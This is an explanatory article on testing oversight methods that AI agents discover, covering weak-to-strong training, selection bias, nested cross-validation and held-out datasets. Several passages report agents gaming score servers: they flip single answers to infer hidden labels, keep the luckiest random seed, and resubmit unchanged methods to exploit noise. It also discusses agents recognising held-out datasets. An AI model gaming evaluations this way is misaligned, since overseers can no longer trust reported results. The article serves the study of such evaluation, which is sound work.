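# Testing discovered oversight methods on datasets, model families and task types their search never saw

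## What an oversight method is and how a search for one is scored

An oversight method is a procedure by which a weaker supervisor (a person, a team or a smaller model) trains or judges a more capable AI model. Research on these methods, called scalable oversight, looks for ways to supply labels, rewards or critiques that stay reliable once models know more about a task than the people supervising them. AI agents have begun to do part of this research by proposing oversight methods, testing them and keeping whichever scores best. The best-scoring method may owe its score to the particular data and models used in the search, so evaluators also test it on data and models the search did not use.

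Most training today depends on supervisors who can tell good behavior from bad. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant, people compare replies to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the assistant is then trained to score highly with it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Its human supervisors cannot reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. They can still give ratings, but some will be wrong, and it is unclear how a strong model will behave after training on them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats this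 problem as near-term, since models already generate vast amounts of code.

If nobody can judge the strong model's answers, researchers can't tell whether an oversight method has worked. They therefore use stand-ins, in which a weak supervisor oversees a stronger model on questions with known answers.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor. Their experiment has three steps:

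1. Researchers take a small pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it further) on a task, using correct labels. This is the weak teacher. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and makes mistakes in doing so.
2. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the teacher's imperfect labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

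Training rewards the student for agreeing with its teacher, errors included, so it is not obvious that the student should end up better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues argue that a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably also tell, to some extent, whether the code follows the instructions. So the teacher only has to indicate the task, and the student can then do it better than the teacher can. In their experiments with GPT-4 family models, students outperformed their teachers in almost every case. The research group EleutherAI later saw the same effect on 21 language datasets with openly available models from other developers.

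The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 10 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. The PGR is 1 if the student does as well as it would have with correct labels, 0 if it does only as well as its teacher, and negative if it does worse than its teacher. EleutherAI points out that a student would score 0 if it imitated its teacher perfectly, including its errors.

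PGR measures the student's gain over the teacher as a fraction of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. If the ceiling were 90% instead of 80%, the same student, still scoring 70%, would have a PGR of only 0.33. When the teacher's score is close to the ceiling, small measurement errors can change the ratio a lot.

### Sandwiching

The other stand-in keeps human supervisors and uses two groups of people, one less capable than the model and one more capable. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, called sandwiching, in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do about a subject, without consulting experts or anything experts have written. Experts check the result only at the end. In Cotra's example,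 people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, although the model has learned from outdated research and uninformed posts as well as good medicine.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys took the place of the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many of which call for specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question so that nobody could read the whole story. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

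| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

If the unaided participants' score stands in for the teacher's and the experts' score is the ceiling, the assisted participants recovered about 0.55 of the gap on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. These figures are only loosely comparable with a PGR from weak-to-strong training, where the ceiling is a model's score. They also come from four participants per task, answering 100 questions in each condition. The researchers excluded a fifth person on each task who, unaided, scored higher than the model and so was not really a non-expert.

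Sandwiching research has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts apply an oversight method until they are satisfied with the model's work. In the outer loop, researchers compare the outcome with expert judgment, revise the method and run the inner loop again. Bowman and colleagues eventually want to make the outer loop unnecessary by finding methods that people can carry out correctly on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

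### Why the correct labels are available, and when they would not be

Both designs use tasks that humans have already solved. Exams come with answer keys, chess puzzles with their best moves, and preference datasets with a record of which reply people liked better. In weak-to-strong training, researchers use these labels to train the teacher and the ceiling model and to score all the models at the end, but not to train the student.

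In real use, a person would replace the teacher, and there would be no correct labels for training the ceiling or scoring the student, so nobody could compute a PGR. Burns and colleagues therefore allow correct labels only for scientific and evaluation purposes. One of their results shows why this restriction matters. A student that trains too long on weak labels starts to pick up the teacher's errors, and its true accuracy falls. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels was highest raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop lost 10 of those points. They call stopping by the correct labels "cheating" and do not count it as a method, because a supervisor who lacks the answers could not do it.

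The people who most need an oversight method cannot check it on the task at hand. EleutherAI likewise argues that even when a model generalizes beyond its teacher in the desired direction, someone has to verify that it did, which takes a signal more reliable than unaided human judgment. Trust in the method therefore has to come from its results on tasks where the answers were known.

Those tasks may also make present results look better than what a superhuman model would deliver, for two reasons. First, Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what humans will say, which would make it easy for a student to copy its human supervisors' mistakes. Today's students have had no comparable practice at imitating smaller models. Second, today's students have read a great deal of human writing on the tasks in question, and knowledge that no human has written down could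 be harder to draw out.

### Method search against hidden labels

Once researchers have a dataset with correct labels and a formula for success, they can search for an oversight method by trying to raise its score. They have long done this by hand. Burns and colleagues scored their methods against correct labels many times while developing them, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. A method search is any such loop that proposes methods, scores them and keeps the best, whether people or AI agents run it. In sandwiching terms, it is an outer loop, and agents can repeat it far more often than people can.

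In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built a search of this kind with nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They describe weak-to-strong training as "outcome-gradable", meaning that a measured result is enough to judge how well an attempt went. Anthropic says it chose the problem for this reason and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

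Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the researchers have removed the correct labels for all training and test questions. The agent thinks of a method, writes the code, trains the student and sends the student's test answers to a server outside the sandbox. The server holds the labels, calculates the PGR and sends back the score. The agent then changes or drops the method, posts what it has learned to a forum that all nine agents share, and submits again, with no limit on the number of submissions.

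Hiding the labels keeps an agent from reading them, but each score still reveals a little about them. An agent can change its answer to one test question and resubmit with the rest unchanged. If the PGR rises, the new answer is correct. Wen and colleagues found agents doing this for the five questions they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random seed (the arbitrary number that starts off a training run), kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Capping submissions stopped this kind of exploit only when the cap was very tight, at around ten across hundreds of hours of search. Under any looser cap, the agents rationed their submissions and carried on. Wen and colleagues concede that their test set had in essence become a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between methods.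 A score on such data is a poor guide to how the chosen method will do on fresh data.

Agents can also submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used this arrangement for a different problem, training models to remove known faults such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. A separate evaluator loads the submitted model and runs it on several benchmarks. For each benchmark, it reports the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new model has closed, which has the same form as PGR. The agents know which benchmarks will be used but never see the test questions, so they cannot adjust the model's answers to individual questions.

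Agents can still score well by luck, and some resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise in the scoring would favor it the next time. Noise also inflates the best result of an honest search, though less severely. Chen and colleagues note that their best result is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

### The parts of a setting

A PGR always belongs to a particular combination of dataset, task type, weak teacher and strong student. Such a combination is a setting. The task type is the kind of judgment that the student has to make, such as ranking chat replies or checking mathematical answers, and one task type can cover many datasets. A change in any of the four parts produces a new setting, as a few examples from these experiments illustrate:

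| Experiment | Dataset | Task type | Weak teacher | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | SciQ | Science questions | GPT-2-level model | GPT-4 |
| EleutherAI | SciQ | Science questions | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Llama 3 8B |
| Burns and colleagues | Puzzles from lichess.org | Finding the best chess move | GPT-2-level model | GPT-4 |
| Burns and colleagues | ChatGPT preference data | Ranking chat replies | GPT-2-level model | GPT-3.5-level model |
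| Wen and colleagues | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | Ranking chat replies | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Qwen3-4B-Base |

The same method can perform very differently in different settings. With plain training on weak labels, Burns and colleagues often measured a PGR above 0.5 for their largest students on language tasks, but usually only about 0.1 for ranking chat replies. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks and less on chess. None of the methods they tried to improve on plain training worked consistently in every setting. One of them, bootstrapping, has a small model teach a slightly larger one, which teaches a larger one, and so on up to the final student. It helped considerably on chess. In preliminary trials, it helped a little on the language tasks and not at all on chat replies.

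Wen and colleagues ran their search on the setting in the last row of the table. They chose its two models partly for convenience, because the gap between them was substantial, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 there, against 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had spent a week tuning. The winning ideas carried over unevenly to mathematics and code. Anthropic warns that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they are given. Someone who wants to use the winning method will have different data, tasks or models, and perhaps no correct labels, so it is unclear how well a high score in the search predicts performance in their setting.

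## How training, method search and final testing are nested

Researchers can measure how well a search score predicts performance elsewhere by holding out some settings before the search begins. The work has three loops. In the training loop, a strong student learns from a weak teacher's labels on one dataset, and researchers score it on test questions from that dataset. The search loop repeats the training loop with one method after another, in every search setting, and keeps the method with the best scores. The final test runs the training loop once in each held-out setting, using only the chosen method.

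| Loop | What it chooses | Basis for the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The student's weights | The weak teacher's labels | A student and its PGR |
| Search | A method | PGRs in the search settings | The winning method |
| Final test | Nothing | None | The winner's PGRs in the held-out settings |

This follows the usual machine learning split into training, validation and test sets, except that the search and the final test use whole settings instead of individual questions.

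Many benchmarks for AI research agents have no such final test. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2026) compares five of them, including MLE-Bench and RE-Bench, and finds that none tests a discovered algorithm on datasets the agent did not work with. The benchmarks use new test questions, but from the same datasets. That is reasonable for someone who only needs a good model for one dataset, but an oversight method is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct labels, so its users always face a new setting.

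The final test loses its value if its results influence the choice of method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a case in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper on removing known faults from models. They kept one benchmark for each fault away from their agents, then picked whichever of the search's leading methods scored highest on it for further tests. As they point out, this turned the benchmark into validation data. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model invents new scenarios, holds a conversation with the model under test and grades its worst behavior. They had not used Petri to select anything in these experiments.

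The final test can also include a small search. When Wen and colleagues tested their agents' methods on mathematics and code, they allowed no changes to the methods but let hyperparameters be tuned. These are the adjustable settings of a training run, such as the learning rate. Choosing the best of several tuned versions is again selection by score.

### Noise and fit

Write Y(m, s) for the PGR that researchers observe when they try method m in setting s. It is the sum of three parts:

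Y(m, s) = q(m) + f(m, s) + e(m, s)

The quality q(m) is the method's average PGR over all the settings its users care about. The fit f(m, s) is how much better or worse the method does in setting s than on average. The noise e(m, s) comes from the particular test questions and the random seed, and averages to zero over many repetitions in the same setting.

A search with k search settings, s₁ to sₖ, picks the method with the highest average observed score:

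m* = the method m with the largest value of [Y(m, s₁) + … + Y(m, sₖ)] / k

The target, q(m*), is the expected score of m* in a fresh setting drawn at random from the settings its users care about. The winner's search score tends to be higher than q(m*), because a method is more likely to win if noise raised its score or it happened to fit the search settings well.

Noise alone can make a search's winning method look better than it is. If a search tries 150 methods that are equally good and fit the search settings equally well, each has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations too high, but there is a 97% chance that at least one will. On average, the best of 150 independent, normally distributed scores is 2.65 standard deviations above the true value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 PGR, the winner looks 2.65 × 0.05 = 0.13 better than it is. This upward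 bias, called the selection effect, grows slowly with the number of methods, from 0.08 for ten methods to 0.16 for a thousand.

Noise of 0.05 is plausible for a fairly large test set. If a student answers 75% of 2,000 questions correctly, its accuracy has a standard deviation of about one percentage point due to chance. That is 0.05 PGR when the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points apart. With 200 questions, about the average size of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, the noise for the same gap would be 0.15.

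The 2.65 is a guide, since real scores are not independent. A search usually tests all its methods on the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises every score and does not help any one method win. Agents also build on each other's work, and 150 variations on a few ideas offer fewer chances for luck than 150 unrelated methods. Methods normally differ in quality too, so part of the winner's lead is usually real.

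Agents can also exploit the noise deliberately by resubmitting an unchanged method. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts, and 26 of them involved this approach, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

Researchers can remove the selection effect using the same dataset. They retrain a student with the winning method and a new random seed, then score it on new questions from that dataset, so any luck in the earlier score does not affect the new one.

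A method that relies on regularities in a dataset will also score well on new questions from that dataset, because they have the same regularities. Wen and colleagues saw agents discover that the most frequent answer to a problem in their mathematics dataset was often correct. On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and which of these groups contained more correct solutions. These methods even did well on test questions that the researchers had chosen to be different, such as harder programming problems. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

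A retest on fresh questions can miss most of the bias in the winning method's score. Suppose again that 150 methods have the same quality, but that their fit to a single search setting varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 PGR, and noise adds a standard deviation of 0.05. The combined standard deviation is 0.11, and the winner's score is on average 0.30 too high. Fresh questions would remove the 0.06 that comes from noise. The other 0.24 comes from fit and shows up only when researchers try the method in other settings.

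The size of the drop depends on the choice of other settings. Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the search benchmarks, but in a different domain or in new scenarios. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Their held-out scores therefore estimate how well a method works on new cases of the same problem. Testing a remedy for lying in general would require a wider range of held-out settings and would probably produce lower scores.

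### Testing a method or testing the search

A final test on held-out settings measures the score of one method, which is what someone who plans to use that method needs to know. Someone deciding whether to run more searches of the same kind needs to know how good a method such a search usually produces. A single winner is weak evidence for that, because the agents might have found something else with different random choices, or another method might have won with different search settings.

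To evaluate the search procedure, researchers have to repeat the whole search with different settings left out. The standard way to organize this is nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the available settings into groups, say five. Closely related settings, such as those that share a dataset, go into the same group.
2. Leave out one group and run the entire search on the other four, from the first idea to the final choice.
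3. Freeze the winning method and score it on the group left out.
4. Start again from scratch with another group left out, until every group has served once as the test.
5. Average the five results.

The five searches may return five different methods, so the average describes the search procedure, not any one method. To get a method for use, researchers run the search once more on all the settings. This leaves no settings for testing the final method, so they use the average from the earlier searches to estimate how well it will do.

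Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in Error Estimation When Using Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, showed that error estimates can be far too low without the outer layer. They generated datasets whose two classes did not differ, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new data. They then tuned two kinds of classifier by ordinary cross-validation, in which parts of the data take turns as the test set, and reported the error of the best version. The reported error was below 30% on 38% of the datasets for support vector machines and on 18.5% for shrunken centroids. On independent data, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance. Nested cross-validation gave estimates very close to the error on independent data.

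Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found that this bias can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms that researchers are trying to measure. They argue that tuning is part of the algorithm and that researchers should repeat it independently for every split of the data. For a method search, that means repeating every decision that depended on a score, including any improvements people made to the agents' instructions after seeing which ones led to high PGRs.

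Nested cross-validation suits AI agents better than human researchers, because an agent can begin each search with an empty forum and no notes, while a person can't forget a dataset after weeks of working on it. The main obstacle is cost. Wen and colleagues spent roughly $18,000 on one search, so five searches would cost about $90,000, plus the cost of the final run on all settings.

Neither of the two agent studies on alignment used this design. Wen and colleagues developed their methods on one dataset, then tested two of them on mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues provide more evidence about a search procedure, since they ran the same kind of search on ten different faults, each with its own search benchmarks and held-out benchmark. In all ten cases, the top method from the search beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. But an untrained model is a weak baseline, and the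 result does not show whether the agents' methods also keep their lead over other remedies.

### DiscoGen

DiscoGen, the system that Goldie and colleagues built, makes it possible to repeat searches with many combinations of datasets left out. It generates tasks for agents that invent machine learning algorithms. Most of the tasks have nothing to do with oversight, but they have the same three loops. Each task specifies:

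- an area of machine learning, such as image classification;
- the parts of the algorithm that the agent has to write, such as the loss function, which measures a model's errors during training;
- the search datasets, which Goldie and colleagues call meta-train;
- the held-out datasets, which they call meta-test.

In one example, the agent has to write the loss function and the neural network for a reinforcement learning system. It can run experiments in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and Freeway, a simple video game. The finished algorithm then has to train new systems for Pusher, a robot arm task, and Craftax, a survival game.

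Each dataset in an area can be used for search, held out or left unused, so d datasets can be split in 3^d ways. Requiring at least one search dataset and one held-out dataset leaves 3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1 splits. The nine image classification datasets, for instance, can be split in 18,660 ways. Together with the other choices, the 14 areas yield about 99 billion tasks. That total exaggerates the variety, since one area, multi-agent reinforcement learning, accounts for 98% of it. The median area has about 60,000 tasks.

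DiscoGen builds every task in two stages. It first creates only the code, data and descriptions for the search datasets. After the agent has finished, DiscoGen creates the test code and overwrites every file except the parts the agent was supposed to write. The agent therefore can't read the test code during the search, and any changes it made to other files are lost.

Goldie and colleagues used a fixed selection of these tasks, called DiscoBench, to test agents based on three open-weight language models. Each agent made three attempts at each task, with up to 24 hours and 80 or 100 actions per attempt. For comparison, the researchers also ran the standard algorithm for each task without any changes. Scores on different datasets come in different units, so they converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A lead of 400 points means that one competitor should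 win about 91% of comparisons. The search datasets and the held-out datasets have separate ratings:

| | All attempts, search datasets | All attempts, held-out datasets | Successful attempts only, search datasets | Successful attempts only, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 1129 | 1144 | 1080 | 1153 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 | 1049 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 | 986 | 954 |
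| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 | 885 | 894 |

An Elo rating only has meaning relative to the others in its column, so the gap to the standard algorithm matters more than the rating itself. Over all attempts, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 98 points behind the standard algorithm on the search datasets and 146 behind on the held-out ones, which lowers its expected share of wins against that algorithm from 36% to 30%. Devstral 2's share fell from 26% to 22%, while GPT-OSS 120B's rose from 20% to 23%. Goldie and colleagues see signs here that agents overfit to the search datasets, but these figures are mixed evidence for that.

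Failed attempts make these figures hard to interpret. Between 52% and 66% of attempts produced a valid solution, depending on the model. Many of the others had syntax errors or hard-coded the dimensions of the search datasets, so they worked only on those datasets. The researchers therefore ran more attempts until each model had three successes per task, leaving out a few tasks where this would have cost too much. In these runs, the expected share of wins was lower on the held-out datasets for all three agents, falling from 46% to 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 37% to 24% for Devstral 2 and from 25% to 18% for GPT-OSS 120B.

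This is a real transfer gap, but its size is uncertain. Elo ratings count wins but not their margins, so they cannot be converted into a loss of PGR. Goldie and colleagues also reserved slow datasets for the final test to save computing time, so the held-out datasets differ systematically from the search datasets. Even so, two of the five held-out image datasets, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-LT, are altered versions of CIFAR-10, which the agents had used in the search. The standard algorithms may also have had an advantage, because people have refined them over many years on many datasets, possibly including the held-out ones.

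Goldie and colleagues also compared the rankings of the agents and the standard algorithm across tasks. On the search datasets, they could sort the tasks into clusters with similar rankings. When they arranged the held-out results in the same order, the clusters largely vanished. They conclude that changing the dataset alone can completely change the ranking. The clusters would have faded somewhat anyway, because they had chosen the order to bring out clusters in the search results, and a pattern selected in one set of noisy data usually looks weaker in another.

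They also describe two discovered algorithms that transferred especially well. One is a loss function for language models that borrows a technique from face recognition. Neither algorithm had the highest score on its search datasets, and the highest scorers generally did not transfer well. The winner of a search may therefore be a worse choice than one of the runners-up, although the search scores alone cannot show which one. (Goldie and colleagues added a further loop around the other three to tune the agent's prompt, an experiment that bears on how many settings a search should see.)

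### A search for kernels

In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) adopted Goldie and colleagues' split between search and held-out datasets and added a step between the two. Their agents write kernels, which are formulas for how similar two inputs are. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses a kernel to predict unknown values of a function from a few known ones. A good kernel captures what functions in a given field tend to look like.

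The main experiment used standard mathematical test functions, which come in families, and had three stages:

1. Agents wrote kernels and scored them on tasks from five families. One search, or campaign, consisted of twelve sessions, each of which aimed to produce one kernel.
2. The researchers froze all the kernels and chose the best one on 50 new tasks from the same five families.
3. They tested the chosen kernel on 60 tasks from six other families, which the agents had never worked with.

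Stage 2 uses new tasks to correct for lucky scores in stage 1. Choosing the best kernel in stage 2 also favors lucky scores, but the effect is small because a campaign has at most twelve candidates. If all twelve were equally good, the winner's score would be inflated by about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise on average. Only the six new families in stage 3 can show whether a kernel fits the original five families too closely.

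The researchers ran seven campaigns in which three language models took turns. Six of the seven chosen kernels had a lower prediction error on the new families than the best fixed kernel in common use, and the average improvement was 3%. The chosen kernel was different in every campaign. In seven more campaigns, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did all the work. Its kernels improved on the standard one by 8.3% on average, with a range of 5.8% to 11.2% and a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across campaigns.

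These repeated campaigns show how reliably the search procedure finds an improvement, which a single campaign could not. With the three-model group, one campaign in seven failed to beat the standard kernel, and a researcher who had run only that campaign would have misjudged the procedure. With GPT-6 Astra, a user can expect an improvement from almost any campaign, at least on these functions. But Suwandi and colleagues used the same five families for every search and the same six for every test, so the spread between campaigns reflects the agents' random choices but not the effect of searching on other families. Nested cross-validation would include that effect, for example by rotating all eleven families through the final test.

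### Keeping the held-out settings hidden

A held-out setting gives a fair test only if nothing about it has influenced the search. The test questions, their correct labels and any scores on them therefore have to stay hidden from the search agent. The identity of the datasets has to stay hidden too, because an agent that knows its method will be tested on code can design the method for code without seeing any of the questions.

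The studies used different kinds of isolation. One of them, NextUnit-Bench, is a benchmark on which agents build models that predict faults and wear in machines:

| Study | What the agents could see | What kept the test data from them |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Chat data without correct labels, and PGRs from a remote server | The search used neither mathematics nor code |
| Chen and colleagues | Names of the search benchmarks and scores on them | Only the evaluator's user account could read the held-out data |
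| Goldie and colleagues | Search datasets, with descriptions and scores | The test code did not exist until the search was over |
| Suwandi and colleagues | Scores on tasks from five families | The final tasks were sealed, and the researchers froze each kernel before testing it |
| NextUnit-Bench | Labeled data from some machines, without the dataset's name | The evaluator ran the finished program offline on other machines |

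Chen and colleagues ran their agents under a user account without permission to open the held-out files. They told the agents that a held-out benchmark existed but did not name it. A separate AI monitor read each method's code before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data.

Such measures protect files but do not stop an agent from recognizing a dataset or guessing which one will come next. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, tested this on NextUnit-Bench, a set of 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, batteries and aircraft engines. They withheld the dataset names from the agents. When asked to identify the datasets from the task documentation alone, GPT-6 Astra named 22 of the 24, and GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each named 18.

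Recognizing a dataset did not seem to help the agents much. The researchers could read the reasoning of two agents, which named the source dataset in about two-thirds of their runs. Those runs did not score detectably higher than the others. The strongest agent's lead over automated machine learning software was also about the same on well-known datasets (23 points on a 100-point scale) as on less-known ones (24 points). One explanation is that recognizing a dataset mainly gives an agent access to the published methods for it, which the agents' own designs usually beat on this benchmark. The researchers could have missed a small benefit, though, because two runs of the same agent on the same dataset sometimes differed by more than 30 points.

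Recognizing a dataset could do more harm in a search for oversight methods, because many of the datasets are public, along with their correct labels. An agent with web access that recognizes one could download the answers. The agents on NextUnit-Bench could use the internet, but a rule forbade them to look for test data, labels or existing solutions. Such a rule works only if agents obey it or somebody checks whether they do.

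Web access can also reveal held-out datasets by accident. Before each search, Chen and colleagues had four AI agents survey the literature on the fault in question, including its best-known datasets and benchmarks. Most of the held-out benchmarks are public, such as StrongREJECT, which tests whether attempts to get around a model's safety training succeed. The agents could easily have named one of these benchmarks in their survey, although they would not have known it was held out.

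Researchers may be able to cut off web access without hurting the search much. When Chen and colleagues did so in one search, they detected no loss of performance. Removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, but together they suggest that researchers could prepare the survey in advance, remove any mention of the held-out benchmarks and run the search offline.

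Researchers cannot remove what a model learned in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. DiscoGen's two-stage construction hides which datasets are held out, but the agents' pretraining almost certainly included text about CIFAR-100 and which algorithms work well on it. An agent that finds CIFAR-10 and MNIST among its search datasets could reasonably guess that CIFAR-100 will be in the final test. The kernel study has the same weakness, because its six held-out families are textbook functions. Suwandi and colleagues randomly reflected and warped the functions in each task, which makes memorized formulas less useful but leaves general knowledge about such functions intact. Test data can also leak through the student if its pretraining included the test questions and their answers. Wen and colleagues say they made sure that memorized pretraining data alone would not solve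 their tasks.

The people who run a search can leak information too, since they usually know the held-out datasets. Wen and colleagues reserved mathematics and code for the final test because agents had found ways to solve both without using the weak teacher or the strong student's own knowledge. The researchers had therefore seen how agents behaved on these datasets before holding them out.

The safest held-out datasets are unpublished. Goldie and colleagues ran their tests before releasing DiscoBench, so the agents could not have read about its particular splits. Now that it is public, future models may learn those splits in pretraining. The researchers plan a private version that agents can reach only through a server, using datasets the researchers have not mentioned publicly.

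## New questions, new datasets and new task types as tests of transfer

Held-out material can resemble the search data closely or hardly at all, and how much it differs determines which faults in a method a final test can reveal. The table gives examples of four levels of difference, assuming a search on one collection of mathematics problems where the student judges whether a solution is correct.

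| Level | What is new | What usually stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | The individual questions | Source, difficulty, format and labeling | Other problems picked at random from the collection |
| Shifted split | The mix of questions | Format and labeling | Harder problems from the collection |
| New dataset | The source of the questions and labels | The kind of judgment | Problems and solutions that another group collected |
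| New task type | The kind of judgment, and with it the dataset | The two models | Ranking chat replies |

Testing a method on new questions from the same dataset mainly corrects for lucky scores, because the new questions still contain any pattern the method may have exploited, such as wrong solutions being shorter than correct ones. A new dataset removes patterns that came from how one group gathered its questions and labels. A new task type also removes patterns specific to the subject.

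A method's fit to a setting, f(m, s), can show how much each level matters. If the teacher and student stay the same, the fit has two parts:

f(m, s) = t(m, task type of s) + d(m, dataset of s)

In the earlier example of 150 equally good methods, luck and fit together make the winner's score 0.30 PGR too high. If a quarter of the variance in fit comes from the dataset and three quarters from the task type, luck accounts for 0.06 of the excess, the dataset for 0.06 and the task type for 0.18. On average, the winner's score would fall by 0.06 on new questions, by 0.12 on a new dataset and by 0.30 on a new task type. A shifted split would produce a drop between 0.06 and 0.12.

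Chen and colleagues use a similar scale for their ten faults. They distinguish a new scenario (a separate part of the same benchmark), a new domain (a different dataset) and a new format (a different form of task). Two of their held-out benchmarks change only the scenario. The final test for power seeking, for example, uses unseen games from the same collection of text adventures that the search used. Six change the domain, and the remaining two change both domain and format. One of those two covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model is processing. Its final test has the model work as an agent with tools. This still tests for the same fault, so it is not a new task type.

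### Borderline cases

A dataset's name is a poor guide to its level. It is more useful to ask where the questions, answers and labels came from.

*TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gathers 26,443 programming problems from ten websites and sorts most of them into five levels of difficulty. GPT-4 solved 31.5% of the easy test problems on its first try, but only 2% of the very hard ones. Suppose the task is to judge finished solutions, and researchers have the same AI models write the solutions to both the easy and the hard problems. Despite the gap in difficulty, the harder problems are then only a shifted split rather than a new dataset, because each model's style and the method of labeling stay the same.

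Conversely, datasets with different names can contain the same problems. About 70% of TACO's programming problems come from one or both of two older collections, APPS and CodeContests. Li and colleagues warn against using either to evaluate a model trained on TACO. After a method search on TACO, most of the questions in APPS and CodeContests would be ones the search had already used.

Two sets of chat preferences from the chipmaker Nvidia, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, are harder to classify. In both, human annotators compare two replies to the same request. Wang, Zeng and colleagues based the newer set on the older one's guidelines (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). Both sets use three to five annotators per pair, drop outlying judgments and exclude pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. But the requests differ. HelpSteer2 contains English requests that ChatGPT users had shared on ShareGPT,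 without any code. HelpSteer3 takes its general and science requests from another collection, WildChat, and adds code and 13 other languages.

A method developed on HelpSteer2 and tested on HelpSteer3 would face new requests, but the replies would be judged by much the same standards. HelpSteer3 is a new dataset for a method that exploits something in the requests, but it is closer to a set of new questions for one that exploits the habits of annotators who follow these guidelines. The company that manages the annotators may also matter. Annotators from Scale AI tended to give firm verdicts, while those from Translated, who handled the other languages, more often called one reply only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, although easier requests could also explain the difference.

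Some benchmarks have labels from an entirely different process. For the chat questions in *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a correct reply, then inserted factual errors to produce a wrong one. Each reply comes in short, detailed and formatted versions, so the wrong reply sometimes looks more impressive. On pairs where it does, even the best reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. A method that had only learned to favor polished replies would fail on these pairs.

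Only about a tenth of RM-Bench's 1,327 pairs are open-ended chat, and the rest cover mathematics, code and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also mixes task types. Depending on the subject, it used checking programs, majority votes, AI judges or manual review to decide which replies are correct. Most of its requests come from WildChat, as do many in HelpSteer3. Both benchmarks are new datasets relative to the HelpSteer sets because their labels are new, and part of their content is also a new task type.

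### The April 2026 search

Wen and colleagues used all of these collections except APPS and CodeContests. They built three testbeds, in which the student had to make a yes-or-no judgment. Each had two test splits, one with new questions from the training sources and one that was meant to be different:

| Testbed | Training data and new questions | Shifted test split |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
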